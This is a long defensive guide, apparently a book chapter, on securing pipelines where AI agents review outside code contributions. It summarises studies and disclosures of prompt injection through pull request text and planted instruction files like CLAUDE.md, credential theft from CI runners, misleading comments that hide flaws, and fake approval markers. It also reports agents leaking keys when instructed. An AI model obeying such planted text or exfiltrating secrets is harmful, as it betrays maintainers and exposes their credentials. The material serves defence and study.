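A contributor can write a comment saying that the code is safe. The evidence on whether this fools a model differs between fixed comments and tailored ones. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, gave eight models 100 short programs, each with one known flaw, and changed only the comments. False claims that a security team had approved the code changed the detection rate by between −5 and +4 percentage points, which chance could explain.

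Thornton didn't test attackers who revise a comment after reading the model's answer. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) did, and its tailored comments overturned more than 90 per cent of correct verdicts on each of four detectors, while one fixed comment overturned 3 to 17 per cent. Those detectors used small or older models, so current models may resist better. But an agent that posts its reasoning on a public pull request gives an attacker the feedback needed to improve the next attempt.

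Cloudflare's results fall in between. Its models detected 67.3 per cent of the scripts on average, but 53.3 per cent when reassuring comments made up less than 1 per cent of the file. Very large numbers of such comments exposed the attack. File length may explain part of the drop to 53.3 per cent, because a few comments make up less than 1 per cent of a file only if it is long, and models do badly on long files anyway.

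Cloudflare recommends removing the comments before the model reads the code, but Thornton found that this made weaker models miss more flaws, since honest comments help. Wu and Nita-Rotaru had a second model remove only the claims that the visible code couldn't confirm, and their attacks then succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. They didn't let the attacker adapt to this filter, so the rate in practice is probably higher. Telling the model to distrust comments achieved little. A project with the budget for two runs could run the model on the code with and without comments, and have a maintainer look if either run produces a warning.

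The pull request's description can mislead in the same way. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that a carefully worded description could get known flaws past a model, and that hiding the description let the model catch all the relevant flaws it had missed. The inspecting model doesn't need the description, and a maintainer can compare it with the code later.

Some comments can keep code from being inspected without having to persuade a model. Semgrep, which applies syntax-tree rules, skips a line marked `# nosemgrep`, and some AI inspection tools skip a whole file marked `@generated`. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes such markers as one way a real finding can be lost before a model judges the code. The pipeline should ignore markers that arrive with a contribution and report any new ones.

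Scanner results can also mislead a model. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested models on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, one flawed and one repaired, with true or false notes from a program analyser. False notes that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes. False notes that a check was missing did no significant harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Having one model verify each note in a separate call recovered 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

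Thornton found that giving a model the scanners' findings raised detection to 96.9 per cent and recovered 47 per cent of the flaws the model had missed without them. These figures are probably too high, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static tools could find every flaw in the test. The two studies are still compatible, and the pipeline should pass the scanners' warnings to the model but leave out any statement that something is safe.

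### Fifty-two alerts, two attacks

In the npm study almost half the packages were malicious. Among real contributions the share is presumably tiny, and this changes what an alert means. Take a hypothetical project that receives 1,000 contributions, of which 2 are malicious, and a scanner that detects 90 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless contributions. On average it would produce these results:

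| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Harmless | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| Total | 51.7 | 948.3 | 1,000 |

The maintainers get about 52 alerts, of which about 2 are real. The other 50 flag contributions from people who did nothing wrong, so a project shouldn't reject a contribution or accuse anyone because of a single alert. Maintainers who find nothing in the first 40 alerts may also stop reading the rest carefully.

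Reducing false alarms would help much more than detecting more attacks. If the scanner caught both attacks every time, it would still raise about 52 alerts. If it flagged 1 per cent of harmless contributions instead of 5, it would raise about 12, and roughly one in seven would be an actual attack.

The same calculation applies to the best results from the npm study, where 98 per cent of IntelGuard's alerts were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, this project would get about 15 false alerts and 2 real ones, so only about one alert in nine would be correct. If the project used both GuardDog and IntelGuard, it would get about 35 false alerts if either tool could raise one, and about 4 if both had to agree. But requiring both to agree would increase each malicious contribution's chance of passing from under 3 per cent to about 14 per cent.

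These calculations are for an attacker who submits only once. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. A careful attacker can improve these odds by running GuardDog and OSSGadget, which are free to download, and submitting only when they report nothing.

### Harm that is not in the files

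No improvement in scanners can remove all their errors. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to questions about harm. A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file could also solve Turing's problem. If a line that deletes a file is added to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program deletes a file only if the original reaches its end, so the checker's answer would show whether the original stops. A real scanner must therefore sometimes miss harm, raise a false alarm or give no answer. It can still be right about many ordinary programs, but a clever author can write one it gets wrong.

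A more practical limit is that the harmful code may be unreadable, or even absent, during inspection. *CHASE* (2026) points out that static analysis cannot handle code that a program assembles while running. Harmful code may also be in a file that no scanner treats as code. The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, for example, hid part of its code in test data. Running the contribution in isolation can reveal some of this code, but *CHASE* notes that attackers can delay the harmful action until the test is over.

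In June 2026 Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated an attack in which the harmful command was never in the repository. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, the README contained ordinary setup instructions. The project's Python package failed on first use, with a message instructing the user to run an initialisation command. That command started a script that fetched a text record from the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and ran its contents, which in the demonstration gave the attacker remote control of the machine with the developer's privileges. A coding agent such as Claude Code would follow the instructions and treat the failure as a routine setup problem.

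0DIN describes the harmful command as invisible to code review, static analysis and the agent. The command itself was not in the repository, but the script that fetched and ran it was. A data-flow rule could look for text that arrives from the network and is run as a command. It couldn't identify the command in advance, and it would also flag many legitimate installers. Maintainers can reasonably set the intake pipeline to reject the pattern anyway, and ask the contributor to include the downloaded script in the pull request, where they can read it.

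Also inspecting the text record would not solve the problem, because the attacker can change the record after the review, like any file on an outside server. The change would not affect the commit's identifier, so a permission tied to that identifier would still look valid. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will actually execute, and that developers treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code.

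### Pass, refuse, request source or escalate

After the checks, ordinary code should choose one outcome for each contribution by going down the table below and stopping at the first row that fits.

| Outcome | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A file matches known malware, an executable has a false file type, or the contribution downloads something and runs it | The job closes the contribution, gives the reason and keeps the record |
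| Request source | Someone has disguised, encoded or compressed part of the code, or a program generated it | The contributor sends a readable version, which starts again at the first check |
| Escalate | A check finds anything else; dependencies, install scripts or build files change; a new marker tells scanners to skip something; or a check fails, times out or leaves a file unread | A maintainer reads the relevant lines before the agent does |
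| Pass | Every check finished on every file and found nothing | The contribution goes on to agent review with the same permissions as before |

A maintainer can override a refusal. A security project may well need malware samples in its tests, for example.

The inspecting model may change a contribution's result from pass to escalate, but it should not change one from escalate to pass. Otherwise, a comment in the contributed code could mislead the model into cancelling a scanner's correct alert. Under this rule, the hypothetical maintainers still have all 52 alerts to read, although the model can suggest which to read first.

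A check that returns no usable verdict should be escalated, because an attacker may be able to cause the failure. When Cloudflare put more than 1,000 reassuring comments in a script, some of the strongest models returned garbled text or refused to answer. A pipeline that looks only for the word "malicious" would treat either response as a pass.

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a separate job in Agentic Workflows that runs after the agent has finished but before anything it proposed takes effect. A model checks the agent's output and code changes for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious changes, and answers yes or no for each. Any yes blocks the output, and so does a failure of the job. A project can add Semgrep and the secret scanner TruffleHog, or turn the model off and use only scanners. By default, the job uses the same model as the agent, so text that misleads the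 agent may also get past the check. Choosing a different model reduces that risk.

A pass means only that these checks, with the rules they had that day, found nothing in the inspected commit. The code may still be unsafe to run, because what it does may depend on a server's reply, the date or another package on the machine, and the inspection covered none of these. Under ZitPit's verdicts, a contribution that passes may go to TEST_NO_SECRETS at most, the same limit as before the inspection.

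A team can easily forget this as it gains experience. In the hypothetical project, the scanner passes about one malicious contribution for every 5,000 received. A team that ran every contribution the scanner passed on a machine with secrets would probably see thousands do no harm, and each one would make the practice look safer than it is.

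## Keeping a contribution from instructing the agent that reads it

An agent that can't run anything may still do harm, because a stranger's text can influence what it reads next and what it writes. In April 2026 Microsoft reported such a flaw in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on GitHub's CI runners. Anthropic had isolated the shell tool and cleared the secrets from its environment, but the file-reading tool ran inside the harness's process. Linux presents a process's environment variables as a file, so the agent could read the key for Anthropic's service from that file. In its injected text, Microsoft described the task as a compliance review and asked for the key in a slightly altered form. The model complied, and GitHub's filter for secrets did not recognise the altered key. Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May.

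An attacker may want to get harmful code accepted rather than steal a secret. If text in the contribution persuades a reviewing agent to overlook a flaw, the maintainer receives a favourable review, and nothing in the logs looks unusual.

### Contributor text and instruction files

The model receives most of a contribution as material to work on. The harness puts the title and description in the prompt alongside the task, and the agent fetches comments and code as it needs them. Newer models more often refuse to follow instructions they find in this material.

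An agent instruction file carries the owner's authority, and the harness loads it before the model reads any of the contribution. According to Isbarov and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, Codex searches the folder tree for AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's component instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

If the runner has checked out a pull request that adds or edits such a file, the harness loads the outsider's version, and the model cannot identify its author. The attack works without running any outside code, so keeping such code away from secrets does not stop it.

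A maintainer can also give a contributor's text, such as "steps to reproduce", the authority of their own instructions by pasting it into an agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar case, an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code followed that instruction in 24 of 25 repeats.

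### Eleven attacks on live repositories

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to try these attacks on real workflows. For each run, it creates a GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits the malicious contribution, records the outcome and deletes the repository. They tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each scenario five times per model. In the theft scenarios, a program checked whether the secret had appeared on GitHub. In the review manipulation scenarios, a model judged whether the review had missed the planted flaw, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand.

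Attacks succeeded against at least one model in 15 of the 23 combinations of scenario and workflow, and every provider's agent fell to at least one serious attack. The next table shows how many attacks worked on each model through each channel. It leaves out an attack on the project's budget, described below.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Agent instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
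| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but seven obeyed both instruction files. The difference came from where the instructions appeared, not how they were worded. The Gemini CLI withholds its model key from the programs it starts but keeps the key in its own process. All three Gemini models refused to fetch it from there when the instruction was in a pull request's description, but fetched it in every run when the same instruction was in GEMINI.md. When a model reworded two of the attacks ten times each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed every version in CLAUDE.md and none in the description.

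Several thefts exploited GitHub's checkout component, which by default writes the job's GitHub token into the repository's Git settings, encoded but not encrypted, so that later Git commands can use it. The agent only had to display that setting and include it in its comment.

The attacks on the agent's judgement did not need a secret or a shell. One pull request added a module to protect a website's forms against forged requests. The module compared secret tokens with the ordinary equality operator, which can take slightly longer when more of a guess is correct, and that difference helps an attacker guess the token. A comment beside the comparison falsely claimed that it took constant time. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file stating that a separate security team reviewed comparisons in such code. Claude's review called the token comparison appropriate and raised only unrelated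 points. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent.

On GitHub, each attack either worked in all five runs on a given model or failed in all five. Five runs are still few. When an attack fails $n$ times out of $n$, the 95 per cent interval that Isbarov and colleagues use has an upper limit of

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2},$$

which for $n = 5$ is 43.4 per cent. An attack that failed every time could therefore still work in up to 43.4 per cent of runs. A project would need 73 failures without a success to bring that limit below 5 per cent. An attacker can also revise the text between attempts. On a different benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

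The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted both instruction files, while the newest Gemini model obeyed both. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since. Two such attacks per model are too few to show whether newer models are generally safer. Isbarov and colleagues warn projects not to count on the next release to solve the problem.

How much an outsider could do with these attacks depends on which event triggers the workflow. The researchers ran the Claude and Codex review workflows under `pull_request`, which normally withholds the agent's model key when the change comes from a fork. Projects that have moved to `pull_request_target` and check out the outsider's branch are in greater danger. The tested workflows used versions 4 to 6 of the checkout component. Version 7 refuses such checkouts by default, so upgrading should remove the most common way for the file to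 arrive.

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, using workflows they wrote themselves. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each platform when the requests were in the instruction file. When the same requests were in a description, they always failed on GitLab, as on GitHub, but on Hugging Face the token theft worked in all five runs and the manipulated review in one of five. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate descriptions from the owner's instructions, but they did not confirm this. A project that changes platform should therefore repeat its tests.

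Tests on simulated tools can miss attacks that work and flag attacks that outsiders can't use. Isbarov and colleagues compared live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task with results from three simulators. Of the 14 combinations that succeeded live, the best simulator missed 10 and the others missed all 14, mainly because a simulated machine has no token in its Git settings. In another case, an attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account but never started from a fork, because GitHub left out information that the workflow required. A simulator would have reported this as a serious flaw, even though no outsider could use it.

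### Two disclosures and the vendors' fixes

*PromptPwnd*, which Daelman wrote for the security company Aikido in December 2025, had already described attacks through ordinary text. Its main example was Google's repository for the Gemini CLI, where a triage workflow pasted each issue's title and body into an agent's prompt. The agent held a model key, a cloud token and a GitHub token, and could edit issues. Aikido tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials, and its crafted issue made the agent write two of these secrets into the issue's text. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

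By default, only users with write access can start the Claude and Codex components, but both have a setting that lets anyone start them. Daelman calls Claude's setting extremely dangerous and says it almost always let Aikido's testers extract a privileged token. Yet Isbarov and colleagues report that Anthropic's own example workflow for triaging issues uses it. Their two attacks on that workflow failed, but each used a single fixed text, so the failures don't contradict Aikido's experience.

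SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* covers an April 2026 disclosure that the researcher Aonan Guan called "Comment and Control". Guan and two colleagues used pull request titles, issues and comments to extract credentials from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic's security reviewer ran the commands in a pull request's title and published the credentials as a security finding. The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent worked only if somebody assigned the malicious issue to the agent.

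All three companies confirmed the findings and paid bounties of $100 to $1,337. Google added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. Anthropic had rated the flaw critical and blocked one command-line program, but Guan argues that it should have allowed only the tools a review needs. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the design. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the companies didn't publicise the flaws. A project that waits for a vendor's warning may therefore never get one.

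Google's fix left the agent with the same tools. Microsoft also recommends standing instructions that identify issues, comments and files as untrusted and limit the agent to one job, but only as an extra layer of defense that blocks simple attacks.

### What people hide in GitHub text

These disclosures show which attacks can work, but not how often people try them. In their November 2026 census, Nakibly and Babo found 2,281 examples of hidden text written for AI agents in issues, pull requests and comments. Only 43 of these, about 2 per cent, were attacks, and the rest were harmless.

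| Use | Examples found | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project coordinating its own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent posts a hidden claim on an issue so that the others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting contributors' agents | 345 | 15% | A template forbids agents to edit the section meant for a person |
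| Attack | 43 | 2% | A forged note claims that an issue has already passed review |

From June to September 2026, the rate rose from 7.0 to 15.4 examples per million new issues and pull requests, mostly because more projects coordinated their agents with hidden markers. This creates a new weakness because anyone who can comment can type the same markers. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attacker copy a real marker, and they didn't check whether the programs that read the markers verify who wrote them. These programs should accept markers only from known accounts. A label that only maintainers can set is safer for permissions.

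They also replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models, using mock tools that only recorded each request. OpenAI's small, fast GPT-5.6 Luna carried out 8 of the attacks at least partly, including 4 of the 8 attacks meant to forge a decision. The other four models carried out none. Small models are cheap enough to run on every new issue, so triage agents may often use the weakest kind of model. Each model responded only once to each attack, and the test did not reproduce the target projects' own prompts and harnesses, so the results show that some of these attacks could work but not how often.

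The stronger models had a different problem. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 16, compared with 6 and 4 without the hidden text. An attacker who can't control the agent may therefore still be able to stop it from handling an issue, so the pipeline should send any empty answer to a maintainer.

None of the attacks worked once the researchers removed the hidden comments. Removing all hidden text would also break the projects' own markers, so the researchers recommend removing only hidden text written by outsiders. An intake pipeline can do this without much loss, because the workflow can supply any legitimate instructions directly. The filter should run every time an agent reads an old thread, since 34 of the 43 attacks were still in place on 10 November, some of them in closed issues.

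Removing hidden comments leaves visible instructions in place, and the census did not count those. The census also excluded agent instruction files, which are a stronger channel, so it does not measure how often attackers use them.

### How the user's request changes the risk

The person who starts the agent also affects the risk. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted data-stealing scripts in 20 real repositories and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary programming tasks. They varied the task, the style of the request and the agent's extra rules across 1,920 runs.

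The task made the largest difference. The theft succeeded in 45.5 per cent of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9 per cent when asked to install the project, 14.8 per cent when asked to add a feature and 8.6 per cent when asked to fix a bug. In a closer comparison, the agent warned the user in 30.9 per cent of installations but only 8.2 per cent of test runs, although it had opened the planted file in most runs of each. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent treats configuration as something to check when setting up a project, but treats test files as something to execute when running tests.

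Very short requests lowered the odds of a theft by about 29 per cent. In the example that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail, the agent was safer only because it did less, making 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopping before it reached the planted test. This example does not fit their suggestion elsewhere that the agent explored more and so discovered the planted files.

Written security rules led to more warnings but did not significantly reduce thefts, often because the warning came after the script had run. These agents could execute code, so the percentages don't apply to an agent that only reads. But a project has little reason to expect a rule such as "beware of malicious instructions" to protect a reading agent much better. The project can at least write the request once, in the workflow, and test that exact wording, whereas a developer typing requests by hand will phrase them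 differently each time.

### Whose instruction files the harness loads

If the harness starts in an empty folder and the agent reads the contribution through a text-only service, the harness never loads the contributor's instruction files. The agent also lacks the project's own conventions, but a trusted job can supply them by copying the instruction files from the base branch, which is the branch the pull request would change. The job should copy them from a recorded commit in the project's own repository, because the contributor's branch may contain altered versions. If the contribution edits an instruction file, the agent sees the edit in the diff and can comment on it like any other change.

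Isbarov and colleagues tested a cruder method, deleting every Markdown file from the checkout before the agent started. This stopped all the instruction-file attacks they had tried, but also hid real documentation from the reviewer. They did not test loading instruction files from the base branch, but that should also work, because in both cases the outsider's file is absent when the harness looks for one.

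A list of files to delete also goes out of date as vendors add new formats in new releases. The Gemini CLI can load custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as ways to attack, but a filter for Markdown would miss them. Copying only a few approved files into an empty folder avoids this weakness.

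Both methods protect only the current review. If a maintainer merges a malicious instruction file, it becomes part of the base branch, and the harness loads it with the owner's authority in every later run. This is another reason for the file policy to hold these files for a maintainer. Neither method affects instructions in the description, the comments or the code itself.

### Credentials and tools

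The one-line setting `persist-credentials: false` stops the checkout component from leaving the GitHub token on disk. It does not protect the model key, which is in the harness's process. GitInject's Gemini attack used a shell to reach the key there, and Microsoft's attack used a file-reading tool.

The stronger protection is to keep the key off the agent's machine. In Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a limited token that lasts for one session and that Anthropic can revoke separately. An intake pipeline could similarly send the agent's model requests through a small relay on another machine, and the relay would add the real key. An attacker might still steal the session token, but it would soon expire and give access to little else.

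The project should list the tools that a job needs and grant only those. A reviewing agent needs no shell, and the shell-based thefts in GitInject failed without one. The agent's file-reading tool should return only the contribution's text and files from the main branch, never files from the runner.

Network access is harder to limit than it looks because an approved address allows everything that anyone can do there. Cowork could contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. A researcher placed a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and an attacker's key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, which the filter allowed because the service's address was approved. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own token. An intake agent should be able to reach only the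 relay, and the relay should accept only model requests.

An agent without secrets, a shell or network access can still waste the project's money. GitHub allows 65,536 characters in a pull request description, and a stranger can fill that space and ask for a very long answer. Isbarov and colleagues found that each such pull request cost $1.11 when Claude Opus 4.7 complied and $0.32 when it refused. The attack worked on every agent they tried. A program that runs before the model can limit input length, answer length and the number of runs per day.

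### A reader without tools

When one job reads the contribution and another posts the result, the reading job may need no tools at all. Anthropic briefly mentions a similar division, in which a sub-agent, an agent that handles part of another's task, reads the untrusted content and returns structured facts in place of the raw text. For intake, the steps could be:

1. Ordinary code collects the title, the description and the diff from a recorded commit. It removes hidden comments and stops if the text is too long.
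2. It sends the text to a model that has no tools, and asks the model to fill in a form. The program that makes the call holds the key, but the model has no way to read it.
3. Ordinary code checks every field. If any value is missing or not allowed, it discards the form and alerts a maintainer.
4. A separate job, which never receives the contribution's text, turns the form into labels and prewritten comments.

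| Field | Allowed values | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | Bug fix, feature, documentation, dependency, other | The value is on the list |
| File | A number from the pipeline's own list of changed files | The number exists |
| Line | A whole number | The file has that many lines |
| Finding | A code from a fixed list, such as "unsafe comparison of secrets" or "new network call" | The code is on the list |
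| Confidence | Low, medium, high | The value is on the list |
| Text aimed at an AI | Yes or no | The answer is present |

The form identifies files by number, since a filename could contain an instruction. A short explanation written by the model would help a maintainer, but it may repeat text from the contribution. The pipeline can show the explanation to a person as an unverified note but should never pass it to another agent.

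A fixed format limits how much can leak but doesn't prevent leaks. If the form has 5 kinds of change, 12 findings and 3 levels of confidence, and the file has 1,000 lines, one entry can take $5 \times 12 \times 3 \times 1000 = 180{,}000$ values, or about 17 bits. A token of 40 hexadecimal digits contains 160 bits, so ten innocent-looking entries could encode all of it. The form is therefore no substitute for keeping secrets away from the agent that reads the contribution.

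This design suits short changes best. A long change may not fit into a single request, and a model that receives it in parts can miss a flaw that depends on two distant files. The project could instead give the model the text-only service's four tools, none of which can send anything out or change the project.

The form can also be trusted too much. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a sub-agent's output more than raw text because the output came from the organisation's own system. A form with valid values can still be wrong, since the stranger's text may have influenced every choice in it. The later job can safely use the form to add a label or call a maintainer, but it should not approve a change or skip a check because the form lists no findings.

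### When the review misses a flaw on purpose

Dividing the work limits what a misled reading agent can do, but the contributor's text can still cause it to leave out a flaw. In GitInject, a false audit notice in a pull request's description was enough to make GPT-4o mini and two of the Gemini models pass over the unsafe comparison, even without an instruction file. Taking away tools and credentials has no effect on this attack, because the model needs neither to leave out a flaw.

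Omissions can be easier to notice if the form requires facts as well as opinions. For example, it could require the reader to list every place where the change compares a password or a token, whether or not the comparison looks safe. A syntax-tree rule can produce a similar list from the code alone, and text in the contribution can't make the rule skip an entry as long as the pipeline ignores the contributor's skip markers. If the rule finds a comparison that is missing from the form, the pipeline alerts a maintainer.

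This works only for flaws that somebody has written a rule for. If a stranger changes a permission check so that it omits one type of account, every line may look ordinary, and no list of suspicious operations will include the change. The agent's review may not mention the flaw either, because the text misled the model or because the model missed it. The maintainer cannot tell from the review which happened, and has to read the change as if the agent had not reviewed it.

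## Human approval: what to ask and what to show

People use "approve" for three different decisions in an intake pipeline: starting an automatic job, releasing a file from quarantine, and merging a change into the main codebase. A team that confuses them can give a permission nobody intended. For example, a maintainer might approve a test run and mention that the pull request is "approved", leading a colleague to merge it.

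| | Run approval | Release from quarantine | Merge approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A maintainer with write access | A maintainer who did not send the file | A maintainer who did not write the change; two for sensitive files |
| What they must see | The jobs that will start, the secrets and tools each one has, and any changed workflow, build or instruction files | The file's hash, type, size and purpose, and a list of its contents if an isolated tool has opened it | Every changed line, and the warnings on the approval screen |
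| What it permits | One run of those jobs on one commit | One use of one file on an isolated machine, until a set date | One exact change to the main codebase |
| What it does not permit | Later commits, other jobs or a merge | Use by the agent or in the main codebase | Anything the contributor adds afterwards |

Each approval should apply only once. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, which summarizes NVIDIA's advice, warns against letting a tool save an approval for a sensitive action. An attacker can later use the saved approval for a purpose the approver never considered.

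### Starting a job

Until a maintainer approves the run, the job does not execute the stranger's code and its agent does not read the stranger's text. An attacker who automatically opens hundreds of pull requests gains nothing from them until a person approves a run. Ignoring a request is as safe as refusing it, because GitHub deletes any run that has waited more than 30 days for approval, according to its *Approving workflow runs from forks*.

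Once a maintainer approves a run, the job starts with whatever token, keys and tools its workflow provides. Approval doesn't remove a hidden comment from the pull request description or a malicious CLAUDE.md from the branch. Run approval limits how many attacks reach the agent but doesn't weaken the ones that do, so the job has to be safe even if a maintainer approves every request.

GitHub tells maintainers to look through the changed files first and to be especially alert to changes in the workflow folder. That is sensible for a job that only runs tests. If the job runs an agent, maintainers also need to check the instruction files and the raw text of the pull request description, since the agent reads both.

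GitHub presents run approval mainly as a way to stop strangers from wasting computing time. An organisation can choose among three settings for pull requests to its public repositories:

| Who needs approval | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|
| People who are new to GitHub and have never had a change merged in the repository | Use an older account |
| Anyone who has never had a change merged in the repository (the default) | Get one typo fix accepted |
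| Everyone outside the repository's members and owners and the organisation | Steal a member's account |

A project that runs agents on outside contributions should set GitHub to require approval for workflow runs from all external contributors. The looser settings exempt anyone who has already had a change merged, and GitHub warns that a malicious user could qualify by getting a typo fix accepted. The stricter setting means some waiting for regular contributors, but it closes that loophole. To decide whether a run needs approval, GitHub checks both the author of the pull request and the account that triggered the event.

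`pull_request_target` jobs always run, whatever the approval settings. The settings matter more when a project uses self-hosted runners (its own machines), because GitHub doesn't guarantee that such a machine starts clean for each job. Code from one approved job may still be on the machine when the next job starts.

Another GitHub setting can undermine merge approval because a single switch lets a workflow's token both create and approve pull requests. The switch is off by default for new organisations, but a team that turns it on so that its repair agent can open pull requests also allows workflows to approve them. The project's merge rule should therefore count only approvals from named people.

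### When the prompt hides the real target

A person can read an approval prompt carefully and still approve something other than what it describes. In July 2026 the security company Wiz published tests of six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a project containing a file that looked like a settings file but was a symbolic link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine. If the assistant edited the settings file, it changed the sensitive one, which could give an attacker lasting access.

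Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity showed the developer the link's harmless name. Claude Code's model had noted in its reasoning that the file was a link, but the approval prompt didn't mention this. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before the developer could respond, so their buttons could only undo the change. Augment didn't ask for approval.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged Wiz's report but had not announced a fix when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replies that consent means little when the prompt shows the wrong target.

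Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected and says versions from 2.1.173 onwards give a warning. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and Wiz does not explain the difference in its post. Anthropic's argument about responsibility is coherent, but it doesn't help a developer who must judge by the displayed name alone.

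Wiz recommends that tools work out where a link leads before showing a prompt, warn when the target is outside the project, and write nothing until the user approves.

A prompt can also be accurate but leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` or `npm install`, for example, doesn't show what the command will run. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented harm.

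### Does a better screen lead to better decisions?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four approval screens. Eighty volunteers reviewed requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke a restriction the user had set.

In their main example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the filename is ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the request to an earlier step.

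| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact inputs, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as the log, with related events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

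Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better also seemed to help, but this is less certain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log (95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The last screen didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

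Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. These reviewers were unpaid volunteers judging unfamiliar office tasks, so maintainers might do better with code they know well. Maintainers might also do worse, because they may see hundreds of honest contributions for each attack and stop expecting one, whereas half of the requests in the study were unsafe.

### The merge approval screen

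The study's four design principles carry over to code. The screen should repeat what somebody asked for, identify the exact action, state its combined effect, and link each claim to its evidence. For a hypothetical pull request that fixes a crash, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact commit | The full identifier, with a notice that the contributor has pushed two commits since the last review |
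| Task, in the project's words | Issue 212: "Crash when the settings file is missing" |
| Resolved file paths | `config/default.json` is a link to `.github/workflows/release.yml` |
| Build, workflow and instruction files | `package.json` gains an install script |
| New dependencies | One package, which brings in 14 others; one of those has an install script |
| Opaque files | `tests/crash.bin`, 48 KB, still in quarantine |
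| Combined effect | "Installing this version will run `make-icons.js`, which this change adds", with links to both lines |
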